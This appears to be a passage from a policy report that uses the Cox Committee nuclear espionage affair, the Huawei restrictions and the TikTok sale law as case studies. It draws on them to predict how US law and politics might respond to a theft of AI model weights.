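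The committee's five Republicans and four Democrats unanimously approved a classified report on December 30, 1998. They released a declassified, 871-page version on May 25, 1999. In it they said that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including every type then deployed on ballistic missiles, and that the stolen secrets gave China design information "on a par with our own."

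The uproar that followed depended on political conflict as well as publicity. The New York Review of Books article *Christopher Cox* notes that similar allegations appeared in 1990, under President George H. W. Bush, without causing a comparable outcry or any improvement in laboratory security. The 1990 reports concerned an older weapon, the neutron bomb, but the politics also differed. In 1999 the president's opponents controlled Congress, had just impeached him, and had spent a year investigating his dealings with China. Congressional panels held 53 hearings and briefings on the suspected nuclear espionage. The reaction to a weight theft could likewise depend on whether Congress and the president were already fighting over China or AI.

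### How much had China gained?

The intelligence agencies gave a more cautious account in April 1999. They confirmed that spying had given China classified information that "probably accelerated" its work on future nuclear weapons, partly by helping its designers avoid less promising approaches. But they did not know whether China had obtained any blueprints, and they saw no sign that it had modernized its deployed missiles.

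Critics attacked the Cox report as soon as it came out. Gordon Prather, a nuclear physicist, doubted its findings on espionage and argued that the Clinton administration had declassified so much that China had no need to spy. Bereuter (1999), a Republican member of the committee, gave a speech to the House titled *An Accurate Reading of the Cox Committee Report* in response to what he called attempts to discredit the committee's work.

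Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation followed with its assessment in December 1999. The physicist W. K. H. Panofsky, who wrote the chapter on nuclear weapons, found the allegations of theft "largely unsupported." He argued that no one could tell how much a new Chinese warhead would owe to spying, to published material or to China's own research. Lewis Franklin, a retired intelligence specialist on missiles, found no credible evidence that China had stolen technology during the rocket investigations. Johnston and colleagues also listed factual errors. For example, the U.S. House Select Committee wrote in *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design Information* (1999) that the United States had never deployed a neutron weapon, when it had deployed three.

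Nicholas Rostow, a former deputy staff director of the Cox Committee, replied that the report was factually accurate and that almost all its important findings rested on classified information. Readers without a security clearance could not check this. The Stanford group had acknowledged that secret evidence might support some of the findings. Two of its five members had a stake in the dispute because they had careers at Lawrence Livermore, one of the laboratories whose security was in question.

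The best check on both sides' claims is a review led by Warren Rudman, a former Republican senator who chaired the president's intelligence advisory board. His panel read more than 700 documents and interviewed more than 100 witnesses. In June 1999 it endorsed the intelligence agencies' account and rejected the extreme views that China had learned very little and that it had nearly duplicated the W88. John Spratt, a Democrat on the Cox Committee, likewise called it "a reach" to say that China's design information was on a par with America's. China had very probably stolen some secrets, but the committee had exaggerated their value.

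The Stanford assessment came out after Clinton had signed both defense bills. If model weights were stolen, outside experts would probably again publish their assessments too late to inform legislation.

### A new agency for nuclear weapons

The clearest result of the nuclear disclosures was a reorganization of the Energy Department, which owned the weapons laboratories. Rudman's panel called the department a "dysfunctional bureaucracy" that could not reform itself, and recommended putting nuclear weapons under a separate agency.

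Three senators had drafted a similar plan in May. Senate leaders dropped it after Energy Secretary Bill Richardson threatened to recommend a veto. In July, after Rudman's report, Richardson accepted a new agency as long as it stayed under his control, and the Senate approved one 96 to 1. The final version, part of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2000, created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) as a semi-autonomous part of the Energy Department. Clinton signed the act on October 5, 1999, but called the reorganization its "most troubling" part and told Richardson to run the new agency himself until further notice. The NNSA opened on March 1, 2000, and got its first permanent head in June.

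The Energy Department had long been the subject of reform proposals, according to the Arms Control Association's *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*. The espionage scandal gave reformers in Congress the votes they had lacked, as Kingdon would have predicted. They did not need everyone to accept the most alarming claims. Rudman's panel supported the reorganization even though it criticized leaders in both Congress and the administration for exaggeration.

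Congress was less consistent about foreign scientists. On June 9, 1999, the House approved a package of security measures from Cox by 428 votes to 0, but voted 266 to 159 against a two-year ban on laboratory visitors from countries on a "sensitive" list. The final act still suspended such visits until the heads of the FBI, the CIA and the Energy Department's counterintelligence office certified that safeguards were in place. It also allowed the energy secretary to make exceptions, and two months after Clinton signed the act, Richardson said he would start making them. Officials might also quickly relax a ban on Chinese engineers handling model weights if the law allowed exceptions.

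### Wen Ho Lee and the laboratories

On March 8, 1999, two days after the *Times* article about the W88, Los Alamos National Laboratory fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born physicist who had worked there for 20 years. The public now knew him as the government's only suspect. In January, the FBI's Albuquerque office had questioned whether Lee was the right suspect, partly because he had passed a lie-detector test in December. According to the Congressional Research Service, the day before Lee was fired, agents falsely told him that he had failed that test and demanded that he sign a confession.

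Investigators did find a serious security breach. Lee had copied large amounts of nuclear weapons code to an unclassified computer and to tapes. He admitted breaking the rules but said he had wanted backups. In December 1999 the Justice Department indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear information but did not charge him with espionage. Lee spent nine months in solitary confinement before he pleaded guilty to one count in September 2000, and the judge apologized to him.

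By November 1999 the FBI had reportedly traced errors in the Chinese document to one of the organizations that assembled the weapons, which may have included Sandia National Laboratories, Lockheed Martin or the Navy. Randy Bellows, a prosecutor who reviewed the case for the Justice Department, found that the FBI had spent "years investigating the wrong crime." The government had also narrowed its search to one laboratory and one man too early. After a weight theft, an AI company and the FBI would face similar pressure to find an insider, even if outsiders had broken in. Chinese-born engineers would be obvious targets of suspicion.

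The scandal changed working conditions for many other people at the laboratories. Richardson considered lie-detector tests for more than 5,000 employees, then cut the number to about 800 after objections. Employees with clearances had to report close and continuing contacts with people from sensitive countries. The Cox Committee had written that almost every Chinese citizen in an official delegation probably had some intelligence task, and more than 80,000 Chinese had visited the United States in delegations in 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Critics Assail Contents of Report on China Spying*. Asian American leaders warned of a backlash.

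Johnston and colleagues argued that the report had also cast suspicion on Asian-born staff at American companies, and that limits on scientific exchanges would make the laboratories less attractive to talented people. The size of the effect on recruitment is hard to judge, because they also wrote that recruitment was already difficult and that the country had too few American-born engineers. Richardson set up a task force against racial profiling in June 1999, and both houses of Congress passed resolutions against prejudice or discrimination. The China Initiative, a Justice Department program against economic espionage that began in 2018, drew similar complaints.

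### What the satellite controls cost

The State Department used its new authority broadly. It treated both satellites and their components as munitions, and applied the same restrictions to allies as to other countries. Universities that built research satellites had to register as munitions contractors before they could discuss a project with foreign partners.

American companies lost market share in these years. Lamb cited an estimate that their share of the market for satellite components fell from 90% in 1995 to 56% in 1999, but nearly all of that period came before the transfer in March 1999, so the transfer cannot explain most of the decline. Ryan Zelnio, writing in *The Space Review* in 2006, put the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing at an average of 83% before 1999 and 50% afterward.

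That drop fits the claim that the controls did serious damage, but other things had changed too. Lamb, who opposed the controls, acknowledged that American satellite makers also faced new foreign competitors, unfavorable exchange rates and European governments that supported their own space industries. Demand was also falling, and customers worldwide ordered only four commercial satellites in 2002. In a market that small, a few contracts can greatly change a country's share.

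The behavior of buyers and competitors is better evidence. The European Space Agency worked with manufacturers on parts they could sell as "ITAR-free," meaning they contained nothing covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's arms-export rules. Officials in Germany and Japan complained about the new system and began looking to European suppliers. The controls clearly drove away some business, though no one has established exactly how much.

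The benefits are also disputed. The Congressional Research Service said that at least three classified studies had reportedly found that American companies' help to China harmed national security. It counted 28 successful Chinese launches in a row after the 1996 crash. Lamb replied that the advice had made Chinese rockets only slightly more reliable, had not improved their range or accuracy, and was much the same as European engineers could have given. The Justice Department never brought criminal charges. Loral agreed to a $20 million penalty, and Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to a $32 million penalty.

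In April 2012 the Defense and State Departments told Congress that most communications satellites could return to Commerce Department control without harming national security. Congress allowed this in a defense act that President Obama signed in January 2013, and new rules for most commercial satellites took effect in November 2014. The ban on exporting satellites to China remained. Congress had imposed the controls about six months after the first newspaper report, and the government took more than 15 years to undo most of them. A rule on model weights that Congress wrote into statute after a theft could easily outlast any danger from the stolen model.

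### The case on the five indicators

| Indicator | What changed | Shift toward national security |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Congress made commercial satellites munitions and restricted foreign visitors to the laboratories | Strong |
| Deciding agency | The State Department took over satellite licensing; the NNSA took over the weapons laboratories but stayed within the Energy Department | Strong for satellites, partial for nuclear weapons |
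| Secrecy | Laboratory staff faced lie-detector tests and had to report foreign contacts; universities needed licenses for some satellite research | Moderate |
| Money | Counterintelligence budgets rose, but Congress refused extra funds for computer security | Mixed |
| Pending safety bills | The Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests; the new agency remained subject to environmental and safety laws | Unclear |

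The budget figures show how hard it is to isolate a scandal's effect. The Energy Department's counterintelligence budget rose from $7.6 million in fiscal 1998 to $15.6 million in 1999, and Richardson asked for $31.2 million for 2000. But Clinton had ordered stronger counterintelligence in February 1998, a year before the nuclear story broke. After it broke, the department raised its request for computer security from $2 million to $35 million. Congress refused the increase in September 1999, and one member said the negotiators wanted to see better management first.

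Neither disclosure threatened a body of safety law the way a weight theft might threaten state AI laws. The nearest equivalent was a dispute over the bill creating the NNSA. Richardson objected that it would blur responsibility for the environment, safety and health at the weapons sites, and 46 state attorneys general urged Clinton to veto it. The final act required the new agency to obey existing environmental and safety laws, which made this a case of layering.

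The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48 on October 13, 1999, eight days after Clinton signed the act that created the NNSA. Republicans had objections to the treaty besides the espionage, so the vote is weak evidence that the scandal was decisive. Some senators had argued that the theft was a reason to ratify the treaty, because China would need to test any weapon based on stolen designs and the treaty would forbid the tests. Safety advocates could make a similar case for international limits on AI after a weight theft.

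The scandal had a more direct effect on technical cooperation. American and Chinese weapons laboratories had been working together since the mid-1990s on safeguarding nuclear materials and verifying arms-control agreements. After the Cox Committee's first conclusions became public in early 1999, Chinese agencies postponed work on verifying the test ban and later canceled other joint activities.

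## Case study: Huawei and telecom equipment

Congress tightened controls on satellites about six months after the first newspaper report, while American action against Huawei took much longer. Ren Zhengfei, a former engineer in the Chinese army, founded the company in Shenzhen in 1987, and it became the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment, such as the base stations that connect phones to a mobile network. A House committee publicly warned against Huawei in 2012, but no federal spending ban named it until 2017. The dispute was over a foreign product rather than a lost technology, and no single spying scandal set it off. The case is therefore a test of how far suspicion alone can move policy toward national security.

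### From the first warning to a ban

Officials had been keeping Huawei out of parts of the American market for years before 2012. *Huawei and U.S. Law* (Mulligan and Linebaugh, 2021) describes Huawei's 2007 attempt to buy a share of 3Com, an American company that supplied cybersecurity systems to the military. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies that reviews foreign takeovers, said it would advise the president to stop the deal, and Huawei's American partner abandoned it. In 2010 the phone company Sprint left Huawei out of a multibillion-dollar contract at the urging of officials and members of Congress.

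Huawei responded in 2011 with an open letter that denied the accusations and invited a formal investigation. The House Intelligence Committee accepted the invitation. Its report of October 8, 2012 advised American companies to avoid equipment from Huawei and from ZTE, China's second-largest telecom equipment maker.

| Step | Date | Time since the 2012 report |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on technology purchases by four federal bodies | March 2013 | 5 months |
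| Pentagon ban for nuclear and homeland defense systems | December 2017 | 5 years, 2 months |
| Procurement ban for the whole executive branch | August 2018 | 5 years, 10 months |
| Emergency order and export restrictions | May 2019 | 6 years, 7 months |
| First rule on foreign-made chips | May 2020 | 7 years, 7 months |
| Money to remove equipment from small networks | December 2020 | 8 years, 2 months |

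The length of the delay depends on what counts as binding action. The 2013 limits came quickly, but they applied only to the Commerce and Justice departments, NASA and the National Science Foundation, and did not mention Huawei by name. A much broader ban followed in 2018, in section 889 of the annual defense act. It barred agencies from buying systems that used Huawei equipment as an essential part, and from dealing with companies that relied on such equipment in their own operations, even if those companies sold the government something unrelated. Huawei sued, arguing that Congress had punished it without a trial, but a federal judge in Texas dismissed the case in February 2020.

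On May 15, 2019, President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign threats to American communications technology. His executive order let the Commerce Department block risky transactions with companies under a foreign adversary's control. The department also said it was adding Huawei to its Entity List of foreign organizations that American companies need a license to supply.

Huawei could still design its own chips and have factories outside the United States make them, and American export law covered few of these chips. According to *Commerce Ramps Up Huawei Export Restrictions*, from the law firm Wiley, the existing rule on foreign-made goods applied only if both the American technology and the finished product were on a short list of sensitive items. In May 2020 BIS extended the rule to Huawei-designed chips that foreign factories made with certain American tools or software.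 In August it extended the rule again to cover other companies' products made with such technology if Huawei was a party to the sale. BIS wrote in the Federal Register (2020) that it wanted to limit the use of American technology to design and produce goods abroad.

The export ban had large exceptions for an emergency measure. Within days, BIS issued a temporary license that let American companies keep supporting existing networks and phones, and renewed it until August 2020. *U.S. Restrictions on Huawei Technologies* (Gallagher, 2022) reported that the Commerce Department approved licenses for at least $61 billion in exports to Huawei between November 2020 and April 2021, although its stated policy was to deny them by default. The companies may have shipped less than that. American suppliers had a lot to lose, since Huawei said it had bought about $11 billion in goods from them in a single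 year.

### What ended the delay

Friis and Lysne attributed the early inaction to the political mood. In 2012 Western governments still hoped that trade would draw China into the international order and make it more democratic. The Trump administration took office in 2017 and rejected that approach, confronting China over tariffs, subsidies and stolen technology as well as telecoms. That year China also passed an intelligence law that requires companies to cooperate with its security services, which gave Huawei's critics a simple argument. Phone companies were also about to choose suppliers for 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, and would be tied to them for years.

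These changes came so close together that the American record alone is not enough to separate their effects. Comparison with other countries helps a little. Australia banned Huawei from its 5G networks in August 2018, nine months before Trump's order, and many European governments tightened their 5G rules without joining a wider campaign against China, so the arrival of 5G probably mattered in its own right. But worry about American networks cannot explain why Washington tried to stop Huawei from getting advanced chips for products it sold elsewhere. That measure makes more sense as part of a broader rivalry with China.

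Officials had also seen export restrictions work in 2018, when ZTE lost access to American chips and had to suspend operations for a time. In January 2019 the Justice Department charged Huawei with financial fraud and with violating sanctions on Iran. BIS cited the Iran allegations as grounds for the Entity List decision, so the government could restrict Huawei without proving in public that it had spied for China.

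### The evidence and the threat

In 2012 Huawei complained that the House Intelligence Committee had given no clear evidence for its concerns, according to Pinsent Masons' *Chinese telecoms firms pose national security risk, US intelligence committee claims*. The committee had put some of its material in a classified annex. In February 2020 American officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that Huawei could secretly enter networks through access points meant for the police. Huawei denied it, and the officials did not publish their intelligence. A year later Mulligan and Linebaugh wrote that outside analysts still disagreed about the security of Huawei's products.

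Friis, a political scientist, and Lysne, a computer scientist, asked whether the security claim came from 5G's technical features or from rivalry with China. They compared official statements and policies with research on computer security, without a statistical test. They found that spying or sabotage could do more damage on a 5G network than on a 4G one. A single 5G network can replace the separate ones that serve phone users, emergency services and the armed forces. It can also connect far more devices and control machines remotely with delays of only milliseconds.

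If buyers could inspect the equipment thoroughly, the manufacturer's nationality would not matter. Huawei had offered inspection in Britain, where since 2010 it had run a center for examining its products under a board that reported to the government's cybersecurity agency. In 2018 the board said it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain had contained the risks. Friis and Lysne argued that no such center could do much better. They cited an estimate that analyzing all the code in Windows would take one person 35 to 350 years, and each update to a product means starting again. Antivirus methods do not help much either, because they compare a suspect system with a clean one, and no clean version exists if the manufacturer planted the flaw.

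Friis and Lysne concluded that the technical concerns were sound but did not make a ban inevitable, and that Washington probably had several motives. Their argument that no one can fully check Huawei's software applies equally to its European competitors, Ericsson and Nokia. Huawei differed because of the government it answered to, so the technical argument depends on a political judgment about China.

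That judgment can be reasonable without proof of spying, since a buyer may refuse any supplier it does not trust. R Street Institute's *Huawei and National Security* called the equipment a potential threat because no one can establish that a Chinese company is independent of its government. Yet the institute, a Washington think tank, doubted that bans would reduce the cyber risk in the long run. The public evidence supported officials who called Huawei an unacceptable risk, but it did not show that the company had spied.

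### Why some countries followed and others refused

From 2019 the Trump administration pressed other governments to exclude Huawei. Defense Secretary Mark Esper warned that countries choosing it could put intelligence sharing with the United States at risk. Most European governments restricted Huawei without naming it. Norway, for example, required at least half of its 5G base stations to come from countries with which it had security cooperation. Its phone companies then chose other suppliers, and China did not complain in public. Sweden named Huawei and ZTE in its ban, and China threatened to respond. Friis and Lysne judged that Washington had mostly persuaded Europe about 5G but not about China as a whole.

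In January 2020, Britain decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of base stations, outside sensitive sites, but in July it ordered Huawei out of its 5G networks. British security agencies said American export controls would force Huawei to find replacement components, which would make its equipment less secure. Some observers thought political pressure mattered more. If the official explanation is right, the United States won Britain over by forcing changes to Huawei's equipment, without proving its original claim about the company.

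*The US Way or Huawei?* (Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen, 2023) used news reports to rate the positions of 70 of the world's larger economies on Huawei in October 2021, on a four-point scale. Eighteen countries used Huawei without apparent restrictions, and six had banned it completely. The paper then used ordered logit regression, a method for ranked categories, to test three possible explanations for these positions: the threat from China, security dependence on the United States, and trade.

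Security dependence on the United States was the clearest predictor of a country's policy on Huawei. With the other factors in that model held at their averages, a country with the fewest American troops had a 44% chance of accepting Huawei fully, compared with 5% for the country with the most. Across the same range, the chance of a complete ban rose from 2% to 25%. Countries that bought more of their weapons from the United States were also more likely to reject Huawei. Of six measures of trade, only imports from China had a clear effect, making acceptance more likely. Trade with the United States made no detectable difference.

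These figures make the comparison between security and trade look more certain than it is. Because there were so few countries, Christie and colleagues tested each explanation in a separate model, and the trade model included only 52 of the countries. Countries with many American troops may also have their own reasons to fear China, as Japan does. There were also clear exceptions, such as South Korea, which hosts a large American force but left the choice open, and the Philippines, a treaty ally that accepted Huawei fully.

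Van der Westhuizen studied two refusals in more detail, comparing Brazil and South Africa between 2019 and 2022. He used academic and newspaper sources, informal interviews with academics, and three focus groups of 10 to 12 students of international relations. Both countries are democracies with cultural ties to the United States, so he expected American warnings to have some appeal.

American pressure to drop Huawei had very little effect in South Africa. In June 2019 the heads of four phone companies told President Cyril Ramaphosa that losing Huawei would endanger more than 100 billion rand of infrastructure investment. Ramaphosa publicly accused the Americans of being jealous of a company that had overtaken them. Huawei's systems cost 30% to 40% less on average than those of its Western competitors, and Washington offered South Africa no money to switch. Many South Africans also cared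 more about affordable internet access than about who might spy on it.

Brazil was more divided. President Jair Bolsonaro's circle was close to Trump and hostile to China, but other ministers and the farm lobby feared losing Chinese customers. China bought 34% of Brazil's exports in 2020, and the United States bought 10%. American warnings about spying sounded hypocritical to Brazilians who remembered that the NSA had tapped President Dilma Rousseff's phone. In February 2021, with Brazil desperate for Covid vaccines, its communications minister asked Huawei for help getting them. Within weeks, Chinese doses were in use and the government announced that Huawei could take part in the 5G expansion. But it kept Huawei equipment out of federal government services.

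Van der Westhuizen did not claim that China traded vaccines for the decision. Trade, existing equipment and the pandemic all favored Huawei in both countries, so the two cases cannot show which mattered most. The student groups also reveal little about how ministers decided. The evidence better supports the finding that Washington described a danger but offered little to people whose main concern was the price of a connection.

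### Which tools grew

The campaign left the government with powers it could use well beyond Huawei. Trump's 2019 order did not name Huawei, so the Commerce Department could use it in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. In October 2022, BIS used rules similar to those from 2020 to keep advanced foreign-made chips from China.

Subsidies grew too. The United States had no major manufacturer that could supply a complete mobile network, so excluding Huawei left carriers dependent on a few foreign companies. Congress overrode Trump's veto to pass the defense act for fiscal 2021, which created programs to support American chip manufacturing and alternatives to Huawei.

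Removing the equipment already in use proved slower than banning it. Many of the carriers that had bought it were small and rural, and in March 2020 Congress set up a program, run by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), to reimburse such carriers for replacing it. Congress provided $1.9 billion that December, but the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) put the approved cost estimates at $4.98 billion. Congress did not let the FCC borrow the remaining $3.08 billion until December 2024. By June 2026, after a May deadline that applied to most participants, carriers had certified that the work was complete for only 53 of 126 projects. Most of the others received extensions. The FCC repaid the loan that September with money from a sale of radio frequencies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury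 after Spectrum Auction Pays Off Rip-and-Replace* (2026).

The export controls may also have strengthened Huawei. *Backfire* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argued that the controls pushed Huawei to replace American technology, with help from the Chinese government, and cost American companies sales. By August 2025 Huawei claimed to have built a complete set of products without American technology. But ITIF also wrote that Huawei had been preparing for such restrictions since 2012. Huawei would therefore have developed some of this self-reliance anyway, and the long gap between the American warning and the ban gave it time to do so.

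General security rules for American phone networks lagged behind the measures against Huawei. In 2024 officials disclosed that Chinese government hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several large American carriers. In a joint advisory in August 2025, American and allied agencies described hackers using known flaws in routers and other devices, including products from the American company Cisco. Banning Huawei could not have fixed those flaws. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that existing law required carriers to secure their networks against such intrusions, but under new leadership it withdrew the ruling that November, calling it unlawful and ineffective. The Huawei ban had given Congress a way to act against China without imposing security duties on every carrier, but it did not cause the FCC's reversal.

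European governments combined the two approaches more closely. The European Union's 5G "toolbox" of January 2020 covered many kinds of network risk. It advised against depending on one supplier and allowed governments to exclude suppliers they distrusted. The toolbox was only a set of recommendations, but it shows that restrictions aimed at a foreign rival can be part of general security policy.

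### What carries over to a weight theft

The delay of more than five years is a poor guide to how quickly the government would respond to stolen weights. Huawei's critics in 2012 had no sudden event to point to, and the government had not yet used its export powers this way. After a theft, BIS could put a Chinese company that received the weights on the Entity List within days, and the president could declare an emergency without waiting for Congress. Slow funding is more likely to recur. If Congress ordered AI developers to protect their data centers against foreign intelligence services, smaller developers might wait years for help with the cost, as rural carriers did.

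Officials could argue against Huawei by describing what China might order it to do, but blaming China for a theft would require evidence of what it had already done. The Iran charges suggest that if this evidence were too secret to publish, the government could instead punish a company suspected of the theft for an offense it could prove, such as smuggling chips.

The Huawei case is less useful for predicting what would happen to safety rules, because carriers had few general security duties that a ban could displace. Another difference is that the bans hurt a foreign manufacturer, its American suppliers and small carriers, whereas controls on model weights would directly restrict the leading American AI companies.

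A Chinese AI service built on stolen model weights would be the closest equivalent to a Huawei base station. A House report in November 2026 already compared Chinese models to Huawei. Congress could fairly easily keep such a service out of federal agencies, but persuading other countries to reject it would be harder, especially if it were much cheaper than the American alternative.

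## Case study: TikTok

TikTok resembles a cheap AI service more than any other Chinese product that Washington has tried to restrict, because ordinary Americans chose it themselves and used it every day. Its algorithm picks short videos for each user based on what that person has already watched. In 2018, the Beijing technology company ByteDance took an app it had bought and relaunched it as TikTok. By 2024, more than 170 million Americans used it.

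American officials said ByteDance could give users' data to the Chinese government or adjust TikTok's algorithm to serve that government's interests. Courts, Congress, two presidents and TikTok's users disagreed about how to respond to this claim. They also had different decisions to make, since judges had to rule on whether the law allowed a ban and users only had to choose whether to keep the app.

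### The blocked orders of 2020

President Trump issued two orders against TikTok in August 2020. The first relied on the emergency he had declared over communications technology in 2019, and the Commerce Department then listed the banned transactions, such as offering TikTok in an app store. The second required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business.

TikTok and a group of its users challenged the first order in separate lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service's *TikTok* (2025) explains that the challengers relied on two exceptions in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which bar a president from regulating personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or the import and export of most "informational materials." Federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the restrictions before they took effect, finding that Trump had exceeded his powers. The judges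 did not need to decide whether TikTok was dangerous, though the Pennsylvania judge remarked that the government had described the threat in hypothetical terms.

An AI company could make the same argument against an emergency order on model weights, since a file of numbers might also count as informational material. A court may or may not agree. The government could reduce the risk of losing by using ordinary export controls, which rest on a different statute.

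President Biden withdrew the first order in June 2021 and negotiated with ByteDance over the second. TikTok proposed Project Texas, a plan to keep Americans' data in the United States under the supervision of Oracle, an American cloud company. Officials decided ByteDance's offer did not reduce the risk enough.

Some evidence supported their doubts. In June 2022 BuzzFeed News reported on leaked recordings of meetings in which TikTok staff described colleagues in China repeatedly opening American users' data. That December ByteDance admitted that employees had used TikTok data to look for journalists' sources. A former head of security compliance at TikTok told Fortune (2024) that staff had routinely shared American data on internal systems that ByteDance controlled. These accounts showed that TikTok's internal barriers were weak, though not that the Chinese government had seen the data.

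### Congress and the classified briefings

Congress first banned TikTok from federal devices in December 2022. In March 2024 House members introduced a bill to force ByteDance to sell the app. Two days later, the Energy and Commerce Committee held a closed briefing and approved the bill 50 to 0. TikTok urged its users to call their representatives, and the calls overwhelmed some congressional offices. Supporters of the bill said the campaign proved that the app could be used to influence politics.

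The House passed the bill on March 13 by 352 votes to 65, and the Senate approved a version on April 23 by 79 to 18, according to the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). The House vote is the better measure of support for the TikTok provisions, because House leaders had combined them with military aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan by the time the Senate voted. A senator who opposed the provisions would have had to vote against the aid as well.

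The law made it illegal for app stores and hosting companies to serve TikTok from January 19, 2025, unless ByteDance sold it. For a sale to qualify, the president had to determine that it would end Chinese control and rule out any "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm.

Members who heard the same secret evidence disagreed about it. After a briefing in March, Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said nothing in it was unique to TikTok. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, voted against the bill, arguing that closing media platforms was what America's adversaries did. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn came out of a Senate briefing alarmed and asked the government to declassify the material so that users could judge it. Many members already distrusted China, so the lopsided votes can't show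 how many the briefings persuaded.

### The Supreme Court

TikTok, ByteDance and a group of creators argued that the law violated the First Amendment. An appeals court rejected their case in December 2024, accepting both of the government's reasons for the law, Chinese data collection and covert manipulation of content. On January 17, 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law 9 to 0, but based its decision only on data collection.

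The government's justification for the law affected how much it had to prove. Courts are much stricter about laws that target what people say than about laws with other purposes, and stopping China from collecting data has nothing to do with the content of videos. The Supreme Court found that Congress would have passed the law because of data collection alone, and did not decide whether fear of manipulation was a valid reason. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, praised the Court for not endorsing the manipulation argument. He reasoned that what the government called covert manipulation could equally be called "editorial discretion."

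TikTok did not seriously dispute how much data it collected, but argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because China had better ways to get such information. The Court replied that judges should defer to Congress's predictions about national security, even if China had not yet used ByteDance in this way. The Court based its decision on the public record and did not consider the classified evidence. Justice Gorsuch welcomed this because the government had not shown that evidence to TikTok or its lawyers.

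The government won without its secret evidence because the justices accepted foreign control as a danger in itself. Chinese law can compel ByteDance to hand over data, and on this view Congress did not have to wait for that to happen. In *Old Scripts, New Platforms*, a 2026 law review essay, Jang and MehChu objected that the United States had restricted a popular app without verifiable evidence of a threat, and argued that officials had revived an old stereotype of Asians as permanent foreigners. Some questions in Congress fit that description. In January 2024 Senator Tom Cotton repeatedly asked TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, about Chinese citizenship and Communist Party membership, although Chew is Singaporean. But the essay does not rebut the concerns about Chinese law and the amount of data TikTok collected, and the Court relied on both.

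After a theft, the ruling would help a government defend restrictions on access to model weights, because the government could point to what China might do next. The help would be limited, since the justices stressed that their decision was narrow and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own analysis.

### A president who would not enforce the law

Trump had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, but by March 2024 he opposed a ban and said it would help Facebook. He later credited the app with helping him win that year's election. On January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, he told the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. The law allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified progress toward a sale. Trump kept renewing the pause until a deal was ready.

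Apple and Google were reluctant to rely on a promise that the government would not punish them. *TikTok on the Clock*, a University of Miami law review article, reports that they kept TikTok out of their American app stores for 26 days and restored it only after receiving written assurances. One Justice Department letter told Apple that it had not violated the law and that the government was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against it. In *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, Rozenshtein (2025) called the legal theory behind this radical and said it would let presidents nullify Congress's foreign affairs powers whenever they found them inconvenient.

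This outcome fits securitization theory poorly. Congress and the Supreme Court, the audiences with formal power, had both accepted the security claim. The measure still did not take effect, because the politician who first made the claim no longer wanted to act on it. A strict law on model weights could fail in the same way if a president came to see it as an obstacle to a trade deal or a burden on favored companies.

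### Users and voters

The Pew Research Center, a polling organization, has asked American adults several times whether they would support a government ban on TikTok.

| Pew survey | Support a ban | Oppose a ban |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 50% | 22% |
| Autumn 2023 | 38% | 27% |
| Summer 2024 | 32% | 28% |
| Early 2025 | 34% | 32% |

About a third of adults in the last of these surveys were unsure. Most of the decline in support came in 2023, before Congress passed the sale law and before Trump changed his position, so neither event can have started it. TikTok was gaining users, which may have made a ban less attractive, but the cause cannot be established from the polls alone. A randomized experiment on support for a ban is better suited to finding it.

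Many users behaved as if they didn't believe the warnings, or didn't care. In January 2025, as the deadline approached, hundreds of thousands of them signed up for Xiaohongshu (also known as RedNote), a social media app run from Shanghai and used mostly by people in China. Anyone who feared Chinese access to their data would have had reason to avoid it. Some joined as a protest or a joke, so the episode shows only that the official warning had little effect on these people. Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* concluded that restricting one platform can push its users toward others with less oversight.

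Congress passed the law even though public support for a ban was falling, but TikTok's popularity later gave Trump a reason to rescue the app. After a weight theft, users would have little reason to resist new security rules unless the government blocked a popular Chinese AI service.

### The deal and who gained from it

In September 2025, Trump approved a plan to transfer the American app to a new company, the TikTok USDS Joint Venture. The deal closed in January 2026. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and MGX, an investment company from the United Arab Emirates, each took 15%. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the law would have treated the new company as foreign-controlled.

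ByteDance was still the largest single shareholder in the joint venture, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance to Have Largest Single Stake in New TikTok US Security JV*. It also kept the intellectual property in the algorithm. Reuters, carried by Hiru News, had reported in September that ByteDance would also keep TikTok's American business operations but give up control of data, content and the algorithm. *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* (Gordon, 2026) said the arrangement looked much like one ByteDance had proposed years earlier.

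The American investors gained a share of one of the country's most popular apps. Oracle, which already stored TikTok's data, became one of the owners. Trump could say he had saved the app. Most of his Cabinet prepared to open accounts in July 2026, according to Fox Business' *Trump Cabinet joins TikTok after DOJ clears platform for federal use*. Users kept TikTok but may not have gained any privacy. Internet Safety Labs found that very little had changed and that privacy risk had increased, partly because the American government might now have easier access to users' data. Jang and MehChu raised the same worry about immigration enforcement.

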